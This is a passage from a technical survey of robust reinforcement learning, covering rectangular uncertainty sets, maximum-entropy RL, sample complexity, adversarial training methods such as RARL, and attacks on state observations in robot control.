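$$\mathcal{U} = \prod_{s,a}\, \mathcal{U}_{s,a}.$$

This is the strictest form of rectangularity, *sa-rectangularity*, where the letters stand for state and action. It makes the problem tractable because the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another, just as for an agent in an MDP. Once the policy is fixed, finding the worst model is therefore an ordinary MDP, in which the adversary's "actions" are distributions over next states and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The usual planning algorithms then work for both the agent and the adversary.

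Physical uncertainty is rarely rectangular. Suppose a drone flies to a customer and back in a steady wind that adds 10 minutes to one leg and takes 8 off the other, so the longest possible delay is 2 minutes. The drone is in different states on the way out and back, so a rectangular set allows a different wind on each leg. A planner using the robust Bellman equation therefore plans for a headwind both ways and a 20-minute delay, and may rule out a flight that the battery could easily power.

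Under a weaker condition, which Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem named *s-rectangularity* in 2013, the adversary still chooses separately for each state, but the designer can link the actions within a state. The difference can be large, as a variation on one of Grand-Clément's examples shows. A robot makes ten trips, each through a left or a right corridor, one of which is blocked. It earns a point for each trip through the clear corridor and nothing for a trip through the blocked one. The best worst-case score depends on when the adversary decides which corridor to block.

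| When the adversary decides | Best worst-case score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| On every trip, after the robot has chosen | 0 |
| On every trip, before the robot chooses | 5 |
| Once, before the first trip | 9.5 |

The first row is the sa-rectangular answer. Either corridor could be blocked when considered separately, so both look worthless, even though at least one is always clear. The second row is the s-rectangular answer, which the robot achieves by tossing a coin. A planner never needs to randomise under sa-rectangularity, but it may have to under s-rectangularity, because the adversary could block any corridor that the robot was certain to choose.

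The last row requires memory. The robot tosses a coin on the first trip, sees whether the corridor is clear, and chooses correctly on the remaining nine. Policies from the robust Bellman equation can't do this because they depend only on the current state. The last row is also the one that matches a contextual MDP, where the context stays fixed for the whole episode. Whether the environment stays fixed is a more basic difference between robust planning and broad transfer than the size of the variations. What a policy learns about a fixed environment stays useful, but the robust Bellman equation assumes an adversary that can make that knowledge useless on the next step.

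### Without rectangularity

Without the rectangularity condition, the worst case is hard to compute even for a fixed policy. In one proof that Grand-Clément gives, adapted from Goh and colleagues, an agent moves through a building without making any choices and earns a point whenever it is in its home room. The adversary sets the probability of going through each door, but the probabilities of entering each room must add up to 1, as must those of leaving it. This rule links the probabilities in different rooms, so the set of allowed models is not rectangular. The agent earns least when each walk away from home is as long as possible, and the adversary can do no better than a tour that visits every room exactly once before returning. Computing the worst-case return would therefore reveal whether such a tour exists. That problem is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast general method for it would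 also solve a large class of other problems that have no known fast method.

Grand-Clément proves that the robust Bellman equation can give the right answer for every reward function, discount factor and distribution of starting states only if the uncertainty set is s-rectangular once all averages of its members are included. A weaker condition on the set therefore works with this equation only if at least one of those three is restricted.

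One such relaxation comes from Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*. It builds every transition distribution from a small number of shared *factors*:

$$T(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i} u_i(s,a)\, w_i(s').$$

The weights $u_i(s,a)$ are known, and the adversary chooses each factor $w_i$ from its own set. In a delivery problem, the factors might describe traffic in dry and wet weather, with known weights for each road. The adversary can make wet-weather traffic worse, but it has to do so on every road at once.

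This set is generally not rectangular, but the planner can still use value iteration if the reward does not depend on the next state. The worst version of a factor is then the one that leads to the least valuable next states. That version is the same on every road, so an adversary would gain nothing from choosing separately for each road. If the reward does depend on the next state, this argument fails, and computing the worst case is NP-hard even with a single factor, as Grand-Clément proved with the help of ChatGPT. The distinction matters little in an ordinary MDP, where one can replace such a reward with its expected value, but in a robust MDP that expected value depends on the uncertain transition probabilities.

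Another relaxation, called "lightning does not strike twice", limits the number of states in which the model may differ from the nominal one. If the drone's planner allowed a headwind on only one leg, it would plan for a delay of 10 minutes instead of the 20 required by the rectangular set. This is still too cautious for a steady wind, but much less so than planning for 20.

### Robustness as a penalty

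The two-route example contains a shortcut. The worst-case value of the short route was its nominal value minus the budget times the gap between its best and worst outcomes, $8.5 - d \times 30$. The same holds at every step of a longer problem with a total variation budget, as long as the adversary has enough probability to move:

$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{p}[X] = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[X] - d\,(\max X - \min X),$$

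where $X$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The planner can skip the search for the worst distribution and subtract a penalty from the ordinary update. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use penalties of this kind for a whole family of rectangular sets, and report that a robust update then takes about as long to compute as an ordinary one. For s-rectangular sets the penalty also shrinks when the policy spreads its probability over several actions, which is the coin toss in the corridors in another form.

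A preference for random actions is already common in reinforcement learning for other reasons. *Maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning adds a bonus for unpredictability to the usual objective:

$$J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is 0 when the policy always takes the same action in a state and highest when it takes all actions equally often, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Researchers had noticed that policies trained this way often coped well with disturbances. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) gave a reason by proving that an objective of this form is a lower bound on a worst-case return. Raising the objective therefore raises a guaranteed minimum, although the actual worst-case return may be well above it.

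In a summary of the work, Eysenbach (2021) suggests that a policy that acts randomly gets practice in recovering because it keeps disturbing itself, and that it learns several ways of doing the task where an ordinary policy learns one. In one test, a simulated robot had to push a puck to a target. The ordinary policy always took the shortest path and nearly always hit an obstacle that had been absent in training. The maximum-entropy policy often went round the obstacle. In another test, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and the experimenters moved the hole to wherever each policy did worst. Both policies always succeeded when the hole moved by no more than 1 centimetre. With shifts of up to 2 centimetres, the ordinary policy almost never succeeded, while the maximum-entropy policy succeeded in 95% of trials.

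The theorem covers changes to the dynamics and the reward, but only those in a set determined by the mathematics. If the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise, the set contains every change that moves the expected next state by less than some distance $\epsilon$. The designer can enlarge the set by increasing the entropy bonus, but cannot choose robustness to friction in particular. The theorem does not cover errors in what the agent observes. The proof also requires positive rewards and adds the entropy bonus to their logarithms, whereas most practitioners add it to the rewards themselves.

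In that more usual form, maximum-entropy training doesn't solve the two-route problem. With $\alpha = 1$ and the nominal model, the courier takes the short route 82% of the time. At $d = 0.1$ this mixture has a worst-case value of about 5.7, compared with 6.8 for always taking the long route. A very large bonus would at most split the courier's trips equally between the routes, which raises the worst-case value to only 6.15. Entropy helps when relying on one way of doing things is the danger, as it was with the puck, but the bonus is the same whichever route has the unreliable bridge. Eysenbach does not claim that the method outperforms algorithms designed for robustness, and recommends it mainly for its simplicity.

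*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves a related theorem about uncertain rewards. For any set of reward functions, there is a single reward function whose maximum-entropy policy is robust to the whole set. But the proof constructs this function from the robust policy, so constructing it this way requires solving the robust problem first.

### How much data robustness needs

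So far the planner has been given the nominal model, but in practice it often has to estimate the model from samples. A robust policy has to hold up in many environments, which could increase the number of samples needed. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) finds that whether it does depends on the distance used to define the uncertainty set. In the paper's setting, a simulator of the nominal environment supplies sample transitions for any state and action. The planner estimates the transition probabilities from these samples, then runs robust value iteration on an sa-rectangular set around the estimate. The sample requirement is the number it needs to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible worst-case value.

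For ordinary planning, with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the number grows as

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3 \varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. With a total variation budget $d$, and for small enough $\varepsilon$, it grows as

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^2 \varepsilon^2}\, \min\left\{\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\ \frac{1}{d}\right\},$$

which is never more than the ordinary requirement. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 0.1$ it is about a tenth as much. An adversary with this budget can send the agent to the worst state with a probability of 10% at every step, whatever the agent has done before. The effects of an action therefore fade after about ten steps, where in the ordinary problem they last for about a hundred, and there is less to estimate.

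The *chi-squared divergence* gives the opposite result. It adds up the squared changes in probability, each divided by the nominal probability:

$$D_{\chi^2} = \sum_{s'} \frac{(p(s') - p_0(s'))^2}{p_0(s')}.$$

Shi and colleagues prove that, with a budget of around 1, the requirement grows as $|S||A|/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about a hundred times the ordinary requirement. No algorithm can avoid the increase, because it is a property of the problem.

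Rare events help explain the difference. If an outcome has a nominal probability of 1 in 10,000, a chi-squared budget of 1 lets the adversary raise it to about 1 in 100. But if the outcome doesn't appear in the samples, the planner estimates its probability as 0, and the adversary can't raise it at all under the same budget. An estimation error of 0.01 percentage points then becomes an error of about one percentage point in the worst case. Under total variation, the adversary can add the same amount of probability to an outcome whether or not it appeared in the samples, so the error stays small.

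Total variation needs fewer samples because its adversary is so disruptive that the distant future hardly depends on the agent. A policy that is optimal against such an adversary may do poorly in the actual environment, so needing fewer samples is not enough reason for a designer to choose total variation. The results also assume a finite set of states and a simulator that can start from any of them, which excludes most robots.

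### When there are too many states to list

A robot's joint angles and speeds take continuous values, so value iteration can't visit every state, and a neural network called a *critic* estimates the values instead. Finding the inner minimum then means searching for the next state with the lowest estimated value. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, start this search from the state the simulator reached. They take ten small steps in whatever direction lowers the critic's estimate, staying within a small box around that state, and train the policy as though the robot had ended up at the final point. When the dynamics are deterministic, searching the box is equivalent to minimising over a Wasserstein set.

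If the critic's estimates are jagged, the search may find a low value that reflects an error in the network rather than a real danger. Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore added a penalty that keeps the estimates smooth. They trained policies only in the nominal simulator, then tested them in 121 variants with mass and friction between 0.2 and 1.8 times their usual values. On a cart that balances a pole, the search improved results when the masses were roughly half their usual value or less, and otherwise made little difference. On a simulated four-legged robot, the version with the smoothness penalty beat ordinary training when the robot had normal or reduced mass and normal or increased friction.

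It also earned more than ordinary training in the nominal environment. Exact planning could never produce this result, because no robust policy can beat the nominal optimum on the nominal model. The ordinary policy must therefore have fallen short of that optimum, and at least part of the gain probably comes from smoother estimates making training easier. The budget is also hard to interpret, because the box is a few thousandths of a unit wide in the robot's state variables and nothing in the method connects that width to a change in mass. The 121 test environments are therefore not the uncertainty set that the policy trained against. Success in them is evidence about those environments, but it lacks the guarantee that an exact robust plan would give.

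## Training against an opponent that disturbs the system

Chen, Liu and colleagues had to search around every simulated state for a worse one. A designer can instead train a second policy to find the damaging perturbations. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, usually shortened to RARL. One policy, the *protagonist*, controls a simulated robot while an adversary pushes on it. RARL uses the same idea as Morimoto and Doya's actor and disturber, but with deep neural networks and a limit on the adversary's force, which Morimoto and Doya had penalised instead.

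At each step, both policies observe the state $s_t$ and act at the same moment. The protagonist $\mu$ chooses an action $a_t$ and the adversary $\nu$ chooses a push $w_t$. The game is *zero-sum*, so the adversary's reward is the protagonist's with the sign reversed, and the objective is

$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t, w_t)\right].$$

Exact methods for such games take far too long when there are many possible actions, so Pinto and colleagues train the two policies in turn:

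1. Start both networks with random weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, run episodes, and update the protagonist to raise the return. Do this a set number of times.
3. Hold the protagonist fixed, run new episodes, and update the adversary to lower the return. Do this a set number of times.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue until performance settles.

The adversary has to keep learning, or the protagonist could memorise how to counter one pattern of pushes. The pushes it learns make physical sense. When a pole leans over a stationary cart, the adversary pushes it further over. When the cart is moving fast beneath an upright pole, the adversary pushes the pole forwards, so the cart has to speed up to stay underneath and may run out of track.

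RARL trains only on a robot with its usual mass and friction. Like Morimoto and Doya, Pinto and colleagues treated modelling errors as disturbances, and reasoned that a policy robust to all disturbances would also cope with changed test conditions.

### Results with and without changed physics

They tested this on five tasks in the MuJoCo simulator. The baseline used TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, and had no adversary. RARL used TRPO for both players. For each task they trained 50 policies per method from different random starting points. The table gives the nominal return of the best policy from each method on each task.

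| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Baseline | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Centre of the pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2D | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

RARL gained 7% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Walker2D, both two-legged robots, and lost about 1% on Swimmer and Hopper. Averaged over all 50 policies, it beat the baseline on all four harder tasks. Ordinary training must have fallen short of the nominal optimum on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, as it did on Chen, Liu and colleagues' four-legged robot. The pushes may have helped by taking the protagonist into states it would otherwise have missed.

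"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" tests policies trained at the standard masses (4.89 for the pole, 6.36 for HalfCheetah, and 3.53 for Hopper and Walker2D) under changed physics. It varies the mass of the pole or torso, varies friction on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, and varies both together on Hopper and HalfCheetah. In its curves and heatmaps, RARL's return falls less than the baseline's as conditions move away from nominal, and is higher for most combinations of mass and friction. The paper leaves out Swimmer because changes in mass and friction hardly affect it.

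### Which changes a force can imitate

The reasoning behind RARL is partly a matter of mechanics. Suppose a robot has mass $m$ in the simulator but $m + \Delta$ in reality, and its motors drive it forwards with force $F$. Its acceleration $\dot{v}$ satisfies

$$(m + \Delta)\,\dot{v} = F, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad m\,\dot{v} = F - \Delta\,\dot{v}.$$

The heavier robot therefore moves exactly like the nominal one with an extra force $\Delta\dot{v}$ holding it back. The same is true of a robot with many joints. A simplified form of the equation of motion that Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, use for simulated robots is

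$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + f,$$

where $M$ describes the masses and how they are arranged, $\dot{v}$ is now a list of accelerations, $c$ covers gravity and similar effects, $\tau$ is the effort of the motors and $f$ is an added force. If the real robot has $M'$ and $c'$ instead, the force that imitates it is

$$f = (M - M')\,\dot{v} + (c - c').$$

So a force can imitate any error in these terms, but only if it can act on every moving part, is large enough, and changes with the robot's acceleration. RARL's adversary only partly meets these conditions. Hopper can move in six independent ways (forwards, upwards, by tilting, and at three joints), but its adversary controls only a two-dimensional push on the foot, while the mass test changed the mass of the torso. The protagonist can't have practised with an exact imitation of a heavier torso, so its better results on that test probably came from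 a steadier way of moving.

The limit on an adversary's force determines how large a drop in friction it can imitate. A robot that presses on the floor with 500 newtons (N) can resist a sideways force of 400 N if the friction coefficient is 0.8, and 300 N if it is 0.6. An adversary that can push the foot sideways with 100 N can therefore imitate the more slippery floor. It would need 375 N to imitate ice with a coefficient of 0.05. Pinto and colleagues give walking on ice after training on carpet as an example of what they want a policy to do, but an adversary limited to 100 N would not prepare a robot for it.

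Exact imitation may not be necessary. Valassakis and colleagues trained policies for a robot arm in simulation and tested them on the physical arm. Some policies trained with random forces that averaged zero, and others with 31 to 67 randomly varied physical parameters, depending on the task. The random forces worked at least as well, though they had only 7 to 13 settings to adjust. Forces that cancel out over time can't imitate a lasting change in mass, so they must have helped in another way. The researchers suggest that the forces widen the range of states the policy encounters. They also point out that the forces don't address observation errors, which needed separate noise and delays.

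*ADAPT* (2026) describes a humanoid walking policy that receives an explicit signal about the disturbance acting on it. Training used forces of up to 40 N. The experimenters reproduced a simulated load on one hand by hanging weights of 1 to 4 kilograms from the real robot's hand. A 4-kilogram weight pulls down with 39 N at rest, and harder when the arm accelerates upwards. The policy handled forces better than an otherwise identical one without the signal, including forces above 40 N.

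Disturbing forces cannot reproduce some changes. In a contextual MDP, a force alters the transition function $T_c$ but not the reward function $R_c$. If a delivery robot's destination moves to the other side of the room, having been pushed about in training won't help, because training still rewarded the robot for reaching the old destination. Forces can reproduce only some changes in layout. A force as strong as the robot could hold it back as an invisible wall would, but a force couldn't reproduce the removal of a real wall without pushing the robot through it. A body with an extra leg has additional joints and motors for which the trained network has no inputs or outputs. RARL's inference is therefore reasonable for moderate errors in physical parameters but gives little reason to expect transfer across a broad family of tasks.

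### Replacing or mixing the action

A designer who uses RARL has to decide where the adversary may push and how hard. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, reduced these decisions to one number, $\alpha$, by letting the adversary interfere with the agent's own actions. They studied two versions. In the first, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$, so the combined policy is

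$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\bar{\pi}(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\bar{\pi}$ the adversary's. In the second, the environment always receives a mixture of the agent's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar{a}$:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar{a}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, the agent requests a torque of 10 and the adversary chooses −10. The motor delivers 10 on nine steps out of ten and −10 on the other with replacement, but 8 on every step with mixing. The average torque is 8 in both cases, but replacement is like an occasional shove, while mixing is like a weak motor or a heavier robot.

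The two versions also call for different policies. Suppose an agent chooses a number between −1 and 1, its reward is the distance of the executed number from zero, and $\alpha$ is one half. With mixing, an adversary that can predict the agent's choice plays the opposite number and holds the reward at 0. If the agent tosses a coin between −1 and 1, the expected reward is one half whatever the adversary does. With replacement, the agent can choose 1 every time and get an expected reward of at least one half. Tessler and colleagues prove that the replacement version always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, and that the mixing version may not. They also show that the replacement version is a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set, so exact planning applies to it. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) gave a learning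 algorithm for this version and showed that the amount of data it needs grows at the best possible rate.

Tessler and colleagues treat both versions as heuristics when they use neural networks. On Hopper, the replacement version worked best when $\alpha$ was between 0.1 and 0.15, while results for the mixing version varied without a clear pattern. They then used the Hopper settings on other MuJoCo robots and tested the agents with masses they had not encountered in training. Both versions outperformed ordinary training on most robots, and usually also did so when there was no disturbance.

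The single number has a drawback, which Tessler and colleagues acknowledge. It defines the perturbation set indirectly, and the set includes only disturbances that an adversary can produce through the robot's own motors. On InvertedPendulum the motor drives the cart, so this adversary can't push the pole directly, whereas RARL's adversary can.

### When the adversary is too strong

The replacement version also failed on InvertedPendulum, where it did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings chosen for Hopper may not have suited InvertedPendulum, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole at all. Pinto and colleagues had already warned about adversaries that are too strong. If a robot's feet can resist 400 N and the adversary can push with 450 N, the robot slides whatever it does. Every policy then earns about the same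 return, so the protagonist has almost nothing to learn from.

A fixed limit on force is hard to choose in advance. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, let the objective restrain the adversary instead. Their protagonist minimises, and their adversary maximises, the ratio

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \|w_t\|^2\right]},$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, such as the pole's distance from upright. Pushing twice as hard multiplies the denominator by four, so it pays only if the cost more than quadruples. This resembles the measure used in H-infinity control, though Lee and Lee note that it lacks the formal guarantee.

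The ratio can restrain the adversary too much. If the cost is $c_0$ without a push and a push of size $w$ adds $kw^2$, the ratio is $k + c_0/w^2$, which is highest for the gentlest push. A hard push is worthwhile only when it does disproportionate damage, for example by knocking the pole over. Lee and Lee's software adds a constant to the terms it divides by, which reduces the advantage of gentle pushes.

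Their results fit this analysis. On a double pendulum, where a fall ends the episode with a penalty, their method had the lowest cost of the methods compared at every level of force, including one above the training limit. It also had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations of changed masses, although the adversary had only applied forces. On a single pendulum, where the episode continues after a fall, the advantage was less clear. These results further support RARL's inference about mass, but they come from only two small systems.

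### When alternating updates destroy stability

Training in turn can fail even if the task remains possible. Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, showed this in 2020 with a system that has a single state variable $x$, the distance from a target. Both players act in proportion to $x$, and in one example

$$x_{t+1} = (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L)\,x_t,$$

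where the protagonist sets $K$ and the adversary sets $L$. The error dies away only if the number in brackets is between −1 and 1. As in Morimoto and Doya's game, each player's effort has a price.

Suppose the protagonist starts at $K = -4.6$. With no adversary, the bracket is 0.63 and the system is stable. If the adversary now trains against this fixed protagonist, $L$ rises to about 2.47, where the bracket is 1 and the error stops shrinking. The adversary's penalty for pushing doesn't prevent this, because the total damage grows without limit as the bracket approaches 1.

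Training can still fail from a better starting point. At $K = -6.6$, the protagonist can withstand its worst-case adversary, and training the adversary settles at $L = -2.56$ with the system still stable. But if the protagonist then trains for long enough against that fixed adversary, $K$ rises until the bracket again reaches 1. This happens because the game is zero-sum, so the adversary's penalty for pushing is a reward for the protagonist, and the adversary pushes harder as the error grows. Once $K$ is above roughly −3.5, this reward exceeds the protagonist's own penalties, so it scores better by letting the error grow.

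RARL limits the adversary's force and doesn't penalise its use, so this second failure doesn't carry over directly to Pinto and colleagues' experiments. The more general problem still applies, because each player trains against an opponent that is about to change, and the best response to the current opponent may be a poor policy against the next one. Zhang and colleagues address this by training the adversary fully after every small update to the protagonist, and by starting with a protagonist that can already withstand its worst adversary. They prove that this keeps the system stable throughout training and converges to the solution of the game, but the proof is for linear systems with quadratic costs.

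Neural-network controllers with built-in stability guarantees avoid some of this risk. In experiments reported in *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020), such controllers stayed stable under the worst disturbances allowed, while RARL and the non-robust methods became unstable or had much larger losses.

### Overfitting to one opponent

Even if training converges, the protagonist may have learned to beat only one adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north with a strength of 10, the robot learns to push north equally hard. When the wind stops, this push moves the robot off course, and when the wind comes from the south, the combined error is 20. If the robot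 had trained with both winds, it could have learned not to push either way, and the error would never exceed 10.

They tested for this by swapping adversaries between training runs. An agent trained with one adversary scored well against that adversary and very badly against adversaries from other runs, even though all the adversaries had the same limits. Agents trained with three adversaries did well against both their own adversaries and those from other runs.

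Their method draws one of $n$ adversaries at random for each episode and updates it only on the episodes in which it played:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\phi_1, \ldots, \phi_n}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta, \phi_i).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the agent's network weights and $\phi_i$ for those of adversary $i$. If every adversary could find the worst attack on a given agent, the average over them would equal the result for one, and using a population would make no difference. The benefit has to come from imperfect training, in which the agent adapts to whatever adversaries exist at the moment. Several different adversaries force the agent to find something that works against all of them, rather than specialise in countering, say, north winds until a single adversary changes the wind's direction. Vinitsky and colleagues say that they lack a compelling theoretical explanation for the benefit.

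The population also supplies a probability distribution over adversaries, since each is equally likely to play.

In the main experiment, the adversaries added up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. This table gives average returns on a validation set, with the robot's torso mass and all of its friction coefficients scaled, and on a separate test set, with friction changed on selected body parts.

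| Robot and tests | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 |
| Hopper, test | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| HalfCheetah, validation | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 |
| HalfCheetah, test | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant, validation | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 |
| Ant, test | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

On the validation set, training against a single adversary left returns about the same or slightly lower, which conflicts with Pinto and colleagues' findings. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that RARL benefited from its carefully chosen points of attack. Three adversaries helped a lot on Hopper, modestly on HalfCheetah and very little on Ant. On Hopper, test results gradually worsened with more than three adversaries, perhaps because they had to share a fixed amount of experience.

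These tests are also relevant to RARL's inference. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that an adversary that adds small amounts to the actions can't reproduce many of the changes in mass and friction. Training against several such adversaries still helped.

### Limits on how fast disturbances change

Another way to weaken an adversary without reducing its range is to slow it down. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, let the adversary choose physical parameters $\psi$ from a set, but limit the change from one step to the next:

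$$\|\psi_{t+1} - \psi_t\| \le \delta.$$

If $\delta$ is 0, the parameters stay fixed for the episode, as in a contextual MDP. If $\delta$ is as large as the whole set, the adversary can choose any parameters in the set at every step, as in most robust planning. Zouitine and colleagues scaled each parameter to between 0 and 1 and trained with $\delta = 0.001$, so a parameter needs at least 1,000 steps to cross its range. This limit suits gradual changes such as wear or a developing traffic jam, but excludes sudden changes such as a shove.

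The experiments compared RARL with and without the limit on five simulated robots, with the adversary controlling three physical parameters on each. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the score of ordinary training in the nominal environment and 1 is the score of M2TD3, a method that searches for the worst parameters.

| Test | RARL | RARL with slow changes |
|---|---|---|
| Worst slowly changing parameters | −0.08 | 1.46 |
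| Worst fixed parameters | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Average over fixed parameters | −0.30 | 1.53 |

RARL did worse than ordinary training on two of the three tests without the speed limit, but much better on both with it. The improvement for the worst fixed parameters is much less certain, because the scores varied widely between training runs. The first test used the same speed limit as training, which favours the slower method, but the two tests with fixed parameters don't have this bias.

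The method has been proven to converge only when the agent can observe $\psi$, but the agents in the table did well even though they couldn't observe it.

### Adjusting the attack to the situation

A limit that is constant everywhere can be too weak in one place and too strong in another. A robot in an open field can recover from a hard push that would send it off a narrow bridge. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, vary the strength of the attack with the state, so that the agent can always still achieve a set share $\lambda$ of what is at stake. If $Q_{\text{nom}}$ is the best return achievable from a state and action without an attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable under the strongest attack, then a *reward-preserving attack* must leave the agent able to earn at least

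$$Q_{\text{worst}} + \lambda\,(Q_{\text{nom}} - Q_{\text{worst}}).$$

With values of 100 and 20 and $\lambda = 0.6$, the attack must leave a value of at least 68 achievable. This permits a strong attack in the open field but only a weak one on the bridge.

The share $\lambda$ also determines how much safety counts. In the earlier courier example, with a budget of 0.1, the short route was worth 8.5 in the nominal model and 5.5 in the worst case, and the long route was worth 7 and 6.8. If each attack reduces the agent's return to exactly the permitted minimum, the long route is better when $\lambda$ is below about 0.46, and the short route is better above that. At $\lambda = 0.6$, the courier would keep using the unreliable bridge. Schott and colleagues prove a more extreme result for attacks strong enough to remove all differences in return. Preserving a share of the reward then leaves the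 nominal ranking of actions unchanged, so the agent may learn to recover from trouble but won't learn to take a safer route.

A neural network has to estimate these values during training. The best achievable return is unknown, so the return that a slightly older copy of the agent can achieve is used instead. The guarantee is therefore limited by how well that copy performs and how accurate the network's estimates are.

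Schott and colleagues took a trained HalfCheetah agent and trained it further under attacks that altered its observations. Agents trained against one fixed attack strength were robust at about that strength and weaker elsewhere. Training against random strengths made agents robust across a wider range. Reward-preserving attacks with $\lambda = 0.6$ gave higher returns than random strengths at every strength tested, and also without an attack. The comparison used one robot and three training runs per setting. Schott and colleagues left attacks on the dynamics, such as RARL's pushes, to future work.

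## Training against small errors in what the agent observes

The attacks in Schott and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment changed what the agent observed but not the robot's body. The harm from such an attack depends on how much it changes the policy's actions, as in Ying and colleagues' bound. A designer can train the policy to respond nearly the same way to every reading that a small error could produce, or train it against an adversary that supplies false readings.

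### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call this problem a *state-adversarial MDP*. It is an ordinary MDP with one addition, a set $B(s)$ of observations that an adversary may show the agent when the true state is $s$. In their experiments the set is a small box around the true state,

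$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s} - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon\},$$

so every reading may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$ at once. The adversary acts like Gu and colleagues' observation disruptor, so the policy responds to $\hat{s}$ while the next state still depends on the true state $s$. If a car's satellite positioning is wrong by a metre, the car stays where it is on the road, but it steers as though it were a metre to one side and may hit a wall.

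For a fixed policy, finding the worst attack amounts to solving an ordinary MDP, as finding the worst transition model did under rectangularity. The adversary's "action" is now the false observation. Finding the best policy is much harder, as a three-state example from the same paper shows. The agent can *stay* or *move*, and moving takes it from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. It earns 1 for moving out of state 1 and 1 for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may show any of the three states at any time. These are the worst-case values of four policies:

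| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first policy is the best one without an adversary, with a value of 100 in every state. The adversary ruins it by showing state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3. The coin-toss policy loses no value because its actions don't depend on the observed state.

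No policy in this example is best from every starting state. To match the 100 that staying earns from states 2 and 3, a policy has to stay for every observation, because the adversary could show it any state. But then it never leaves state 1, where tossing a coin is worth 50. In an ordinary MDP, and in a robust MDP with a rectangular set, the planner can choose the best action for each state separately. Here the policy has to respond the same way in every state that could have produced the same observation, so improving the value of one state can lower that of another. There can still be a best policy for a given starting state, but it may do poorly from another.

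All four policies in the table depend only on the current observation. An agent with memory could do much better. If it knew it had started in state 1, it could move once and then stay, ignoring every later observation, which would give a value of 100.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain the general reason in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. Against a fixed adversary, the agent faces a *partially observable* MDP, where each observation gives only partial information about the true state, and past observations and actions give more. In their test, an agent crossed a grid with traps while an adversary misreported its position by one square. The best memoryless policy for the undisturbed grid repeatedly hit a trap. A planning program then found a policy with eight memory states that almost eliminated the adversary's effect. However,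 the program was given the adversary's rule, and a new adversary could look for weaknesses in the new policy.

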